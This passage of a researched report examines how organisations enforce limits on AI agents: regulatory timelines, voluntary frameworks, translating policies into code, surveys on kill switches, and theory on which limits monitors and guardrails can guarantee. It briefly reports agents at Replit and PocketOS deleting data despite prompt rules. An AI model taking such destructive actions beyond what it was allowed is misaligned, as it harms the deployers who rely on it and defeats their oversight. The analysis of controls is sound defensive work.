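Neither article applies yet. High-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments that took effect in July postponed them (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). Under the official EU text, both articles will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to safety components of regulated products from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market or in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission must also write guidelines on applying both articles,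 which could settle some of the open terms.

### Voluntary frameworks from NIST, ISO and Singapore

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. EPIC's *Framing the Risk Management Framework* describes it as voluntary and explains its four functions. "Govern" covers policy decisions and culture, "map" the context and possible harms, "measure" assessing risks, and "manage" the steps to reduce them. The four functions are processes, and NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) says the actions under them are not a checklist. NIST is now revising the framework.

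ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, also mainly requires processes. A comparison published by NIST matches parts of the framework to clauses on risk assessment, risk treatment and impact assessment in the standard's final draft. Under such clauses, the company with the payments assistant would identify the risk of wrong payments and decide how to treat it. It could follow this process and choose either a cap at the bank or a training course for staff, but only the cap could stop a payment.

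NIST's newer work on agents could lead to more specific requirements, but it is at an early stage and places no obligations on deployers. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes an initiative launched in February 2026 to support industry-led standards, open protocols for agents, and research on agent security and identity. NIST also asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and on agent identity and authorisation by 2 April.

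A separate NIST project, now called "Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems", is meant to produce control overlays. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines these as "fully-specified sets of cybersecurity controls" with supplementary guidance. Planned uses include single agents and groups of agents. The overlays will draw on an existing NIST catalogue of security controls, and NIST has released an annotated outline for predictive AI. An overlay for agents could bring deployers much closer to enforceable rules than the 2023 framework does, but each deployer would still have to supply its own payment limits and lists of recipients.

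Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), gives the most direct guidance on technical limits. It advises organisations to prefer deterministic limits, which give the same result every time, to instructions in a prompt. If an agent must not use a tool, the organisation should block the agent's access instead of telling it to avoid the tool. IMDA accepts that a model may be the best safeguard against harms that are hard to define, such as offensive content. It also recommends requiring human approval for irreversible actions, and blocking them if nobody is available to approve them.

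These recommendations cover technical capabilities as well as processes, but compliance is voluntary, as the law firm Bird & Bird (2026) points out. IMDA also leaves each organisation to decide which actions count as high-stakes. In one of IMDA's case studies, Dayos, which sells office automation software, scored each type of IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles password resets alone, needs an engineer's approval to correct links between systems, and does not make security changes. Dayos thereby turned "high-stakes" into a list of request types that a program can look up.

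### Translating one sentence

Many company policies contain a sentence like "agents must not share customer data inappropriately". IMDA gives following a nuanced data-sharing policy as an example of a complex task, on which an agent is more likely to make mistakes. If the company with the payments assistant wants software to enforce the sentence, it has to replace each part with something a program can look up:

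1. "Agents" becomes a list of identities, which covers the assistant's own account and those of any agents it starts.
2. "Share" becomes a list of tool calls that can carry information out, such as sending an email, uploading a file or posting in a chat. Bank transfers belong on the list too, because the payment reference can contain a customer's name.
3. "Customer data" becomes a label on the files and tables that hold customer records. Software also has to attach the label to whatever the assistant writes after reading them, as FORGE and Tether do.
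4. "Inappropriately" becomes a list of permitted recipients, here the company's accountant for any record and each customer for their own.
5. "Must not" becomes an action by the gateway, which holds any other call that carries the label until the data protection officer decides. If nobody answers, the call stays on hold.

The company can then test the rule on cases before relying on it.

| Proposed action | What the rule does | What would settle whether that is right |
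|---|---|---|
| Email the customer list to the printing firm | Holds the email | An exact check |
| Email a customer their own invoice | Allows the email | An exact check |
| Forward a supplier's email that quotes a customer's complaint | Allows the email, because supplier mail has no label | A judgement about meaning |
| Email sales totals by region to an investor | Holds the email, because the totals come from customer records | A judgement about whether anyone could identify a customer |
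| Send the accountant all 40,000 customer records to answer a question about one | Allows the email | A decision that the author never made |
| Put customer records in the prompt, which goes to the model's provider | Nothing, because this is not a tool call | A decision that the author never made |

Even the exact checks depend on how the company builds its tools. If the assistant opens the whole customer list and then emails one person an invoice, the software has to treat the email as containing every customer's data, so the gateway holds the email even though the invoice is harmless. A tool that fetches one customer's record at a time would prevent many of these false blocks.

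A guardrail model or a person could decide the two cases that need judgement, though each would make some errors. The policy doesn't answer the last two cases, so someone with authority over the data has to decide how many records the accountant may receive at once, and whether sending them to the provider counts as sharing. The automated reviewers that Yang and colleagues tested often lacked such decisions too.

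A company can avoid some of these questions by keeping the data away from the agent. In another of IMDA's case studies, Terminal 3, a data privacy company, uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the head of human resources issues a digital authorisation that lists the employee records the agent may access, the limits on expense claims and the largest total transfer. Protected hardware checks each action against this authorisation. It also withholds salaries and bank details from the agent and gives it only reference codes, so the agent has no such data to leak. Terminal 3 says this works because the hardware does the calculations. The approach would not suit an agent that has to read customers' complaints to answer them.

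### Letting a model write the rules

Translating every sentence by hand takes a long time, so Mondl, Maisel and Brock use a language model in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (June 2026). Their system turns an agent's system prompt, its tool descriptions and the organisation's policy documents into rules in Cedar, the language that Amazon's policy engine also uses.

The system first uses the tool descriptions to generate a schema, which lists the actions and data fields that a rule may mention. A model (Gemini 3 Pro in the tests) then writes candidate rules. Ordinary software rejects rules that contain syntax errors, mention fields that don't exist, contradict one another or can never have any effect. Other language models judge whether the rules match the meaning of the original text. The first model uses the objections to revise its rules. While the agent is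 working, a policy engine applies the finished rules without consulting a model. If the engine fails, the system blocks the action.

Mondl and colleagues tested the system on simulated work with medical records. Hong and colleagues had earlier written an 88-rule policy for these tasks with help from a model, and had coded 23 of the rules by hand. Mondl and colleagues used the new system to translate the same policy, then replayed recordings of agents at work and counted the runs in which the new rules would have blocked something.

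| Tasks | Controls when the run was recorded | Runs blocked | Runs that tried to change a record | Of those, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 91 of 300 | 89 | 89 |
| Ordinary | Tools with fixed input formats | 173 of 300 | 84 | 79 |
| Ordinary | The same tools plus 23 hand-coded rules | 167 of 300 | 86 | 85 |
| Adversarial | None | 36 of 50 | 34 | 34 |
| Adversarial | Tools with fixed input formats | 41 of 50 | 33 | 33 |
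| Adversarial | The same tools plus 23 hand-coded rules | 42 of 49 | 32 | 32 |

Mondl and colleagues take the high block rates as a sign that their rules cover more of the policy than the hand-coded ones. This is probably true, because the new rules blocked many runs that had already passed the 23 earlier checks. But the test counts violations of the generated rules, so it doesn't measure whether those rules match the policy. If the model had mistranslated the policy as "block every change", the system would have scored 100% in the last column. To measure accuracy, people who know the policy would have to judge a sample of the blocked and allowed actions.

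The rules blocked 253 of the 259 ordinary runs that tried to change a record, which is worrying for anyone who wants a useful agent. Mondl and colleagues' totals suggest that the rules also blocked runs without such an attempt, although the researchers write that this cannot happen. In the second row, for example, 94 of the blocked runs contained no attempt to change anything.

Two rules account for much of this. One requires the agent to restate which patient it is dealing with before making a change, and the other requires confirmation of the change. Each fired 416 times, more often than any other rule, perhaps because the agents had nobody to ask in the simulated tasks. A working agent could respond to the block by asking for confirmation, which a recorded one can't do, so the replay overstates how much work the rules would prevent. It doesn't show by how much, because Mondl and colleagues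 chose to measure coverage rather than usefulness.

Mondl and colleagues give no figures, but in field testing they saw that people tend to write rules that are too strict when the stakes are high. The agent then becomes much less useful, and developers respond by switching the protection off entirely. The researchers hope the models that judge meaning will catch such rules, which a syntax checker cannot do.

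The policy document was also incomplete. Some limits in the code of the earlier team's tools could not have been derived from the policy text, so Mondl and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 4.7, copy them from the code to make the comparison fair. Fourteen of these limits fired during the replay, one of them 280 times. A company that translates only its policy documents could miss limits that exist only in its older software.

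Automatic translation is riskiest where the policy's author left something undecided. The generating model interprets instructions using general knowledge, so it could turn "inappropriately" into a plausible list of recipients that nobody at the company chose. Such a rule can pass every syntax check and may also pass review by a second model. Cedar is readable enough for a security engineer to notice the list, but the engineer may not have the authority to approve it. It would be safer for the model to send the policy's owner a list of unanswered questions before writing any code.

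### "Pretty Please" and hard enforcement

Once a company knows what its policy means, it still has to choose how to enforce it. In Baracaldo's September 2026 framework, a policy's definition can be strict or fuzzy, and its enforcement can be hard or soft. Hard enforcement is deterministic, while soft enforcement relies on a model and may fail.

A list of forbidden words is strict, so ordinary software can enforce it. A policy such as "prevent hateful speech" is fuzzy and needs a trained classifier. Baracaldo considers both pairings suitable and sometimes recommends using them together. For a policy against sycophancy, where a chatbot flatters users or agrees with them too readily, soft enforcement is currently the best option. Some newer tools fall in between, splitting a complex instruction into small steps and checking or repeating each one. Her example is Mellea, a project of her employer,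 IBM.

A strict policy should not have soft enforcement when hard enforcement is available. Baracaldo calls this combination "Pretty Please" enforcement, because the developer only asks the model to comply. Developers may be tempted to use it because it works, or seems to work, for any policy that someone can put into words. One of her examples is a prompt that an AI-generated Google search summary suggested for an agent that assigns work to other agents. It includes the rules "never share personal data, always verify claims, and use markdown formatting". The model receives the ban on sharing personal data in the same way as the formatting preference.

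Baracaldo objects to counting such prompts as enforcement, but not to using them as guidance, since they can help an agent plan. She also warns against treating a prompt and extra safety training as two layers of defence, because both act on the same model. She attributes the Replit deletion to "Pretty Please" enforcement, which explains why nothing stopped the agent but not why it tried to delete the data.

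Baracaldo's framework is a good way to find rules that a company has left in a prompt for convenience. The daily payment cap is the obvious case, since it is strict and the bank can enforce it. But hard enforcement can still be inaccurate. She gives "remove SSN and names" as a strict policy that software can enforce by searching for patterns. Names, unlike US social security numbers, have no fixed format, so a search for capitalised words would remove "March" and miss "maria". Baracaldo suggests adding a looser search for near matches, which would find more names but probably also remove more ordinary words.

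Rules can also conflict. In Baracaldo's example, one policy forbids an agent to send emails, while another requires it to alert an emergency contact if a user is at risk of self-harm. Many policy engines give the prohibition priority, which would block the alert. Some AI frameworks instead choose whichever policy most resembles the user's request, so the outcome may depend on the user's wording. The company has to decide in advance which policy takes priority.

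### The case for general wording

General wording in laws and company policies takes work to turn into exact rules, but it lasts longer. A duty to provide a "stop" button "or a similar procedure" can apply both to today's recruitment software and to a kind of agent that nobody has built yet. If the AI Act named a particular policy engine or a list of tool calls, the EU would have to amend the law whenever the technology changed. Guidance is easier to update. According to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the Singaporean framework appeared on 22 January, and IMDA had revised it by 20 May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

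A rule's exact wording can also miss its purpose, as the ban on destructive git commands did at PocketOS. A ban on "destroying data" would have covered the database deletion, although the agent might have ignored that too. Following a rule that is too exact can itself cause harm. If a hospital lets only a patient's own doctor open their records, an emergency room doctor can't check them for allergies.

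General wording lets a person use judgement, but an agent that makes thousands of tool calls a day can't ask someone about each one. The company has to make most of the judgements in advance and provide for exceptions. Hospitals do this with a "break-the-glass" policy, which Baracaldo describes. An emergency doctor treating a patient may open that patient's records despite the normal rule. Software can check that the doctor is on duty in the emergency room and record the use of the exception for later review.

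The sentence about customer data can therefore stay in the company's policy, with the enforceable rule attached to it and a named person responsible for both. If the company later gives the assistant a tool for making phone calls, the list of ways to share data will be incomplete. The general sentence still covers phone calls, so the person responsible has a reason to add the new tool to the list before the assistant uses it.

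## How many organisations have these controls, and why many do not

Three surveys with different questions and respondents produced the figures of 35%, 56% and 60% that articles about AI agents often cite as the share of organisations that cannot stop one. Only the 60% figure measures how many organisations lack a control, and even its accuracy depends on how much respondents knew about their employers' systems.

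### What the surveys measured

ISACA (2026), a professional association, polled more than 3,400 people who work in IT audit, governance, cybersecurity, privacy and emerging technology. When asked how quickly they could halt an AI system because of a security incident, 56% didn't know, 32% thought they could do it within 60 minutes, and 7% thought it would take longer. The 56% measures what individuals know, and a privacy officer may not know how to halt an agent that an engineer in the same organisation could stop in seconds. The question was also about "an AI system", which could be a chatbot that takes no actions.

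Kiteworks, a data security company, surveyed 225 security, IT, compliance and risk leaders in the last quarter of 2025 for its *Data Security and Compliance Risk Forecast Report* (2025). It found that 60% had no kill switch for agents, 63% could not enforce limits on an agent's purpose, and 55% could not isolate AI systems from the wider network. With 225 respondents, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about six points either way on the 60% figure.

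Every organisation in that survey had agents on its roadmap, but some may not have been running any yet. Among organisations just starting with AI, 79% had no kill switch, but some of these may have had no agents to stop. Kiteworks also contrasts the 40% that could stop an agent with the 59% that kept a human in the loop, which it counts as watching rather than stopping. But if those people have to approve an agent's actions in advance, they can also stop those actions.

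The Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reports a January survey of 418 IT and security professionals. When an agent exceeds its scope, 38% require human approval for the action, 24% require a log entry, and 11% block the action automatically. Required approval can also stop an action, so up to 49% may have a control that can stop such actions.

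The 35% figure comes from WRITER (2026), which sells a platform for AI agents. WRITER and the research firm Workplace Intelligence surveyed 1,200 executives, and 35% weren't very confident that they could "pull the plug" on a rogue agent that was causing financial or reputational damage.

| Figure | Who answered | What it measures | Sponsor, and what it sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1,200 executives | Low confidence that they could stop a rogue agent | WRITER, an agent platform |
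| 56% | Over 3,400 professionals | Not knowing how quickly they could halt an AI system | ISACA, AI courses and credentials |
| 60% | 225 security, IT, compliance and risk leaders | No kill switch for agents in place | Kiteworks, data security software |
| 11% | 418 IT and security professionals | Automatic blocking when an agent exceeds its scope | Token Security, agent security software |

People at the same company could truthfully give very different answers to these surveys. Suppose the company with the payments assistant can freeze its payments at the bank and has practised doing so. Its head of security would tell Kiteworks that a kill switch is in place. Its privacy officer might tell ISACA that they don't know how long a shutdown takes, and its marketing chief might tell WRITER that they aren't very confident.

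### How the figures changed in repetition

WRITER has published several versions of its result. Its press release says that 35% of executives "aren't very confident", while WRITER's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026), a blog post from the same day, says that they "couldn't immediately" pull the plug. The download page for the full report, WRITER's *AI adoption in the enterprise* (2026), states that 23% of executives "can't stop a rogue agent" and does not explain the different number. The same page divides respondents into six departments: HR, finance, legal, marketing, sales and "CS". The list omits IT and security, where people are most likely to know how to stop an agent.

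By May the claim had become stronger. Wondrasek (2026), in *The 35% Problem*, writes that 35% of organisations cannot shut down a rogue agent. He dates the survey to April and May, although WRITER collected the answers between 17 December and 25 January. He divides the 35% into three technical failures, such as a shutdown that leaves other agents running, but WRITER's announcement contains no such breakdown. He also treats Kiteworks' 60% as corroboration, but that figure measures a missing control at one set of companies, so it cannot confirm low confidence among executives at another.

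The other two figures have also reappeared without new data. Frank Balonis, Kiteworks' own chief information security officer, repeated the 60% in a TechInformed column as a startling finding from a recent report. ISACA's 56% appeared in a March preview, in *The AI Security Gap* and in the later full release, *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026). ISACA (2026) also published a 59% figure for Europe, from a subset of the same poll. Someone searching for evidence could easily mistake these pages for four studies.

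Kiteworks ran a new survey of 459 respondents in the second quarter of 2026. Its *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk* (2026) gives the share without a kill switch as 70% in one place and 79% in another. The two figures may measure different things, because Kiteworks distinguishes a formal, documented ability to terminate agents from automatic termination. But Kiteworks compares both with the earlier 60% and concludes that the gap has widened.

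That conclusion is weak because Kiteworks surveyed a different group of organisations, and only 64% of them had deployed AI. The percentages are shares of all 459 respondents, including those with no AI to stop. If all the organisations with a kill switch (30% of respondents) had deployed AI, then 53% of AI users lacked one, compared with 70% of all respondents. On the stricter figure, 67% of AI users lacked one. Either way, most organisations using AI reported no kill switch, but there is no good evidence of a trend.

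### Sponsors and self-report

All four sponsors sell something that a worried reader might buy. This affects which questions they ask and which answers they put in a headline, though it doesn't make their numbers false. Token Security paid for the survey of 418 professionals and helped write the questions, while the Cloud Security Alliance's own analysts interpreted the answers. WRITER's motives are unusually clear from Workplace Intelligence's *Case Study*, which quotes WRITER's vice-president of communications praising Workplace Intelligence for "driving lead velocity", meaning that its surveys bring in potential customers quickly, and for more than 100 media hits from an earlier survey.

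Two Cloud Security Alliance surveys, published five days apart, found different rates of incidents involving AI agents. In the one commissioned by the security company Token Security, 65% of organisations had had an incident in the past year. In *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), commissioned by another security company, Zenity, the figure was 47%. The 18-point difference probably reflects who answered and what they counted as an incident.

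Respondents may understate the gap, even though sponsors have a reason to exaggerate it. In the Token Security survey, 68% of respondents were highly confident that they could see all their agents, yet 82% had discovered unknown ones within the past year. The survey also found that 66% reported clear guardrails for what agents may do, but respondents could count a sentence in a system prompt as a guardrail.

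Respondents have less room to overstate their controls when asked about testing. Only 12% of ISACA's respondents said their organisation had a documented and regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI systems, and 39% didn't know whether a documented process existed. In Kiteworks' later survey, 23% of organisations with AI in production had never tested whether they could terminate an agent.

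Survey answers can be wrong even about plain technical facts. Kiteworks acknowledges that 33% of its respondents claimed to send records of AI data access to a central system, while only 29% claimed to create such records at all. Kiteworks also warns in its 2025 report that AI analysed the data and helped to write the text, which may have introduced errors. The surveys suggest that a tested way to stop an agent was uncommon in early 2026, but they can't support a precise percentage.

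### What the products contain

Product inventories avoid some of these problems because researchers can examine what a product does instead of asking managers what they believe. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 of the most widely used agents across six categories of information, including autonomy and control, evaluation, and safety. A control missing from one of these agents affects many deployers. Such an index can show which controls a developer offers, but not which ones a customer has switched on.

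Wang and colleagues examined 21 production systems in April 2026. Of these, 16 let people restrict what an agent can reach, and 14 let them write rules for it. They also classified 14 ways of writing rules, which they call policy layers, by what makes the agent obey. Five of these layers relied only on the model complying with its prompt.

The count of five is approximate. Wang and colleagues name four examples, and only two of them, Claude Code's CLAUDE.md file and Cursor's rules files, appear in their table of 14 layers. They also relied on public documentation, so they could have missed controls that companies don't disclose.

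At least two of the five products do have real controls: software enforces Claude Code's list of blocked commands and Cursor's administrator policy. But in both products, software doesn't enforce the rules that users can write in plain English. Wang and colleagues found this pattern throughout the inventory. Reliable enforcement required configuration files, program code or administrator access, so people without those skills or rights got the weakest kind of enforcement by default. A manager who types "never touch the production database" into a rules file may wrongly believe that this gives the company a reliable control.

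One reason for the gap may be that many users lack the skills to write an enforceable rule. Having a model write the rules doesn't yet solve the problem. Wang and colleagues cite a research system whose model produced only about 71% of the necessary rules.

### Testing the explanations

People in the field offer several other explanations. The evidence for each is indirect, because the surveys mostly count missing controls without establishing why they are missing.

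**New tools that cover one platform.** Some companies may have had no policy engine because the tools were so new. Kiteworks, WRITER and the Cloud Security Alliance collected the answers behind the 60%, 35% and 11% before Amazon's policy engine became generally available in March 2026 and Okta's controls for agents at the end of April. In Kiteworks' first survey, 34% of organisations were planning to add a kill switch. But the newness of the tools can't explain why a company gave an agent an unrestricted password, because logins with reduced access and payment limits at a bank are much older than AI agents.

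Survey evidence also suggests that companies have to work across several platforms. About three quarters of WRITER's respondents reported using at least three AI vendors. Wang and colleagues found that products also store their rules in different formats, so a company with three kinds of agent may have to write and maintain the same rule three times. A central gateway would reduce this work, but only 43% of organisations in Kiteworks' first survey had one for the data that AI systems use. It is not known how many companies have gone without a control because of the extra work.

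**No one is clearly responsible.** The surveys support this explanation better than any other. When ISACA asked who would be responsible if an AI system caused harm, 28% named the board or executives, 18% the head of IT or technology and 13% the head of security, while 20% didn't know. Kiteworks' *2026 Data Security and Compliance Risk Report* (2026), which summarises its later survey, reports that 39% treat AI data governance as an extra duty for an existing role, and only 24% have a dedicated team. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* describes similar confusion about who manages agents' logins and access in another Cloud Security Alliance survey, this one of 228 professionals.

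Only 21% of organisations in the Token Security survey had a formal process for retiring agents. Without one, an agent may keep its credentials after the employee who built it leaves, because nobody is responsible for cancelling them.

It is less certain whether unclear ownership causes the missing controls. Kiteworks found that organisations whose boards were not engaged in AI governance scored 26 to 28 points lower on its measures of AI maturity. But a well-run company may brief its board and build a kill switch without one leading to the other.

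**Strict rules block useful work.** In experiments, FORGE's strictest rules prevented about half of an agent's ordinary tasks, and Mondl and colleagues saw developers switch off protection that was too strict. The Cloud Security Alliance's figures are consistent with this, since more than three times as many organisations refer an action to a person as block it outright. But rules that fit the task well can improve results, as the airline checks did. Strictness also can't explain why some organisations lack a kill switch, since a kill switch doesn't interrupt work until somebody uses it.

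Kiteworks argues that companies choose monitoring over containment partly because monitoring satisfies auditors, but it offers no data on what auditors accept. ISACA's poll is loosely consistent with this idea. It found that 38% of organisations had a formal, comprehensive AI policy, up from 28% a year earlier, but only 12% had a shutdown process that they tested regularly. Laws and standards also mostly require processes or records. However, writing a policy is cheaper than building a control, so companies might well start with the policy even without pressure from auditors.

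Kiteworks' own results also count against the argument, because companies that were mainly trying to please auditors should at least have good records. In its later survey, 67% of organisations had no audit trail that would reveal tampering, and half could not produce a complete record of AI data access within one business day. The explanation is plausible but has little direct support.

**Deployers depend on providers for some controls.** A deployer can't put its own check in front of a tool that runs on the provider's servers, and it can use only the settings that a product includes. Wang and colleagues found only two systems, Cursor and OpenClaw, with a way to narrow an agent's permissions after someone had widened them. In Kiteworks' first survey, only 36% of organisations could see how their partners handled data in AI systems.

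Dependence on providers explains missing controls inside a provider's product much better than it explains unrestricted access to the deployer's own accounts. The deployer usually decides which credentials the agent gets, and it can set limits at its own bank or on its own database.

### Deployments that need little control

Many agents do work in which a mistake would do little harm. In the Token Security survey, 53% of organisations let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and had people review riskier actions. Another 24% kept a person involved in most tasks, and only 13% reported fully autonomous agents. Kiteworks' first survey found more organisations using or planning internal assistants (39%) than agents that make decisions (24%).

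An agent that summarises published reports, with no access to email, money or customer records, needs a restricted login and perhaps a limit on its computing spend. Closing the program is enough to stop it. A company that runs only such agents might tell a surveyor that it has no kill switch, and this would be no cause for concern. A policy engine and a team to maintain it could cost the company more than the mistakes they would prevent.

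This argument holds only if the company knows which agents it has and what each can access. The 82% that discovered unknown agents had not assessed those agents' risks beforehand. An agent with a low-risk task can also have high-risk access, as happened at PocketOS.

A more useful survey would measure what share of the agents that can move money, delete live records or send data outside the company have a limit enforced by software, and report when somebody last tested it. None of the headline figures measures this. A company can check its own agents by listing what each agent's credentials allow, attempting a forbidden action with harmless test data, and timing how long an employee takes to shut the agent down.

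## Which limits can be guaranteed, and which cannot

A limit that passes every test might still fail on an email that nobody thought to try. For some limits, a mathematical proof can rule this out because it covers every possible email, but the guarantee holds only if the real system matches the proof's assumptions.

### What makes a limit reliable

A limit is reliable if, under stated assumptions, it stops every forbidden action and wrongly blocks no more than a stated share of permitted ones. Making forbidden actions rare isn't enough, because rare failures add up over thousands of actions. The assumptions must be stated because no limit holds in all circumstances. An administrator at the bank, for example, could switch off the payment cap. The share of wrongly blocked actions must be stated because otherwise the best limit would be one that blocks everything, which would leave the assistant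 unable to pay any supplier.

Ray calls a check "sound" if it catches every violation of its rule, and "transparent" if it never interferes with an agent that is following the rule. A check with both properties enforces the rule exactly as written. For example, a check that enforces a cap of 1,000 correctly blocks a genuine invoice for 1,200, and the resulting delay is due to the rule rather than an error in the check.

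### Rules with a definite moment of violation

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out in 2000 which rules a monitor can enforce if it watches a program step by step and stops it just before a violation. The monitor knows what the program has done and what it is about to do. It doesn't know what the program will do later, or what it would have done in other circumstances. A rule therefore has to meet three conditions:

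1. The rule judges each run of the program on its own, without comparing it with other possible runs.
2. Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
3. Every run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

Together, these conditions mean that every violation happens at a definite moment. Computer scientists call such rules safety properties. The daily cap is one, because the payment that takes a supplier's total above 1,000 breaks it.

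Rules against leaking information can fail the first condition. Suppose an investor asks whether the company's largest customer has left, and the assistant replies "no". Whether this reveals anything depends on what the assistant would have replied if the customer had left. If it always replies "no", the investor learns nothing. A monitor that sees a single run can't determine whether the reply leaked information, because that run doesn't show what the assistant would have replied otherwise.

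The usual solution is to enforce a stricter rule that does meet the conditions. Schneider's example forbids a program from sending any message after it has read a file. This prevents leaks through later messages, but it also blocks harmless ones. FORGE and Tether similarly treat whatever an agent writes after reading a secret file as secret, which explains some of their false blocks.

Ray's example of a rule that fails the third condition is that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. Suppose the assistant pays the printing firm 400 and has sent no confirmation an hour later. It hasn't broken the rule, because it can still send one, and the same is true after a day or a year. If it never sends one, it breaks the rule, but not at any particular moment.

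No check that decides on each payment in advance can enforce this rule exactly. A check that blocks the payment wrongly stops an assistant that would have confirmed it, while one that allows the payment can't reverse it if the assistant never confirms it. A mechanism that can delay actions could hold the payment until the confirmation arrives, but this works only for actions that can wait, and the assistant would be confirming a payment that nobody has received.

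A company can often get most of what it wants by changing the rule.

| Rule | When a violation happens | Can a check prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Every payment is eventually confirmed | At no particular moment | No |
| Every payment is confirmed within ten minutes | When the ten minutes run out | No |
| The assistant makes no new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed | When it makes the new payment | Yes |
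| No payment goes out before a person has approved it | When the payment goes out | Yes |

The second rule has a definite moment of violation, but the monitor can't prevent it because, as Schneider points out, stopping a program does not stop the clock. The third rule doesn't guarantee a confirmation, but it allows only one unconfirmed payment at a time. The company could also have ordinary software send the confirmation as soon as the bank reports a payment, instead of relying on the assistant to send it.

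A monitor can observe some events, such as the passing of time, but not prevent them. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, extends the theory by separating these events from actions that a monitor can stop. A direct debit can also be an event that a monitor only observes. If the printing firm can collect money from the company's account by itself, a check on the assistant's payments may detect the debit but can't block it. The check can guarantee a cap on what the assistant pays the firm, but not on what the firm receives.

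### Judging a text before it has any effect

A check on payments can wait until the agent proposes one, but a guardrail that reads a program or a message has to decide earlier, from the text alone. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves when such a guardrail can avoid all errors. The paper treats a policy as a set of forbidden texts, and a perfect guard as a program that blocks all of them and nothing else. If a model can produce any text, a perfect guard exists exactly when some algorithm finishes on every text and correctly reports whether it is forbidden.

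Half of the proof is immediate, because an algorithm that decides the policy can serve as the guard. The other half shows how to build such an algorithm from a perfect guard. The guard takes a prompt together with the model's output, so classifying a particular text first requires a prompt that can lead to it. A program can find one by trying every prompt with every possible random choice by the model, and this search must eventually succeed because the model can produce any text. Running the guard on that prompt and the text then determines whether the text is forbidden, because a perfect guard never makes an error.

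For some policies, no algorithm can always determine from a program's text whether the program would break the policy. One example is a policy that forbids any program that deletes the customer database. In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether the program will eventually stop. For any program, it is possible to write a second one that first simulates it, without affecting anything else, and then deletes the database. The second program deletes the database if and only if the first one stops. A guard that could always recognise database-deleting programs from their text could therefore be used to determine whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

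For a policy like this, every guard is wrong about infinitely many texts. If a guard were wrong about only a finite number, a programmer could make it perfect by listing the corrections in a table. A guard with no misses must therefore block infinitely many permitted texts. Amer and colleagues warn against assuming that these blocks are harmless, because a blocked text might contain a warning or a remedy that somebody needs.

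Preventing the deletion is much easier while the program is running. A monitor can let the program run and stop it if it tries to delete the database, so it doesn't have to predict whether that will ever happen. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor makes no errors if somebody has listed the harmful actions and the monitor can see and stop every action. This is a strong theoretical reason to limit what an agent can do instead of trying to judge everything it writes.

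The result doesn't help when the harm is in the text the agent delivers. A monitor can detect that the agent is about to send an email, but if the rule depends on what the email means, the monitor has to assess the text before it is sent. Sometimes the harm comes later, for example when the recipient runs an attached program. A monitor on the recipient's computer could then stop the harmful action.

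Real models have a maximum output length, so the number of possible outputs is finite. A perfect guard therefore exists in principle, because a table could list the correct verdict for each output. But if no algorithm can decide the policy, there is no general method of producing the right table for every maximum length. The theorem also doesn't establish how often a guard makes errors in practice. A guard could be wrong about infinitely many strange texts and still be right about almost every email the company sends.

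A low average error rate is less reassuring when an attacker chooses the texts. Suppose one email in 10,000 comes from an attacker, one attack in ten succeeds, and each success costs the company at least 50,000. The company loses at least 0.50 per email on average, or 500 a day if it handles 1,000 emails a day. This is true no matter how accurate the guard is on ordinary email.

The company's personal data rule is hard to enforce, with or without Turing's result, because its meaning is unclear and its judges make mistakes. Somebody has to define personal data precisely before anyone can ask whether an algorithm can decide the rule. If the definition is "any name in the customer database", ordinary software can search for the names. If it is "anything that would let a reader identify a person", reasonable people will disagree about some emails, so there is no agreed set of forbidden texts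 to which the theorem could apply. The rule is therefore not a clear example of a policy that no algorithm can decide.

### Vassilev's argument about prompts

Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, makes the broader claim that "no finite set of guardrails" can withstand every adversarial prompt. He said this in a June 2026 NIST statement about his mathematical proof. The proof, in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. The paper also appeared in the journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026.

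The argument concerns the shortest program that can print a given prompt. A prompt of a million zeros has a very short program, while a prompt of a million random digits probably doesn't. The proof has four steps:

1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can make one longer by adding harmless words.
2. Only finitely many programs have a length of at most n, so for infinitely many forbidden prompts, every program that prints them is longer than n.
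3. Suppose a checker could verify a proof of this fact for some prompt. A search program could then go through prompts and proofs until the checker accepted one, and print that prompt.
4. The search program needs only some fixed instructions and the number n, so for a large n it is much shorter than n. It would be a short program printing a prompt that no short program can print, which is a contradiction.

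The checker therefore can't verify the fact for any prompt once n is large enough. But the fact is about the length of programs, whereas a guardrail has to recognise whether a prompt is forbidden. Suppose a company forbids every prompt that contains the word "payroll". There are infinitely many such prompts, so the argument applies, and for many of them no checker can prove that they lack a short program. A simple word search would still catch every one. So the theorem doesn't imply Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy.

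A second theorem covers real models, which accept prompts only up to a certain length, but its argument has another weakness. For any prompt, there is a program that contains the prompt and prints it. Since prompts have a maximum length, every prompt has such a program no longer than n if n is large enough. The statement that the checker is supposed to verify is then false for every prompt, so the checker is correct never to accept it. A perfect filter also exists in principle, because the number of prompts is finite. However, Vassilev is right that nobody has the resources to test every prompt that fits into a modern model.

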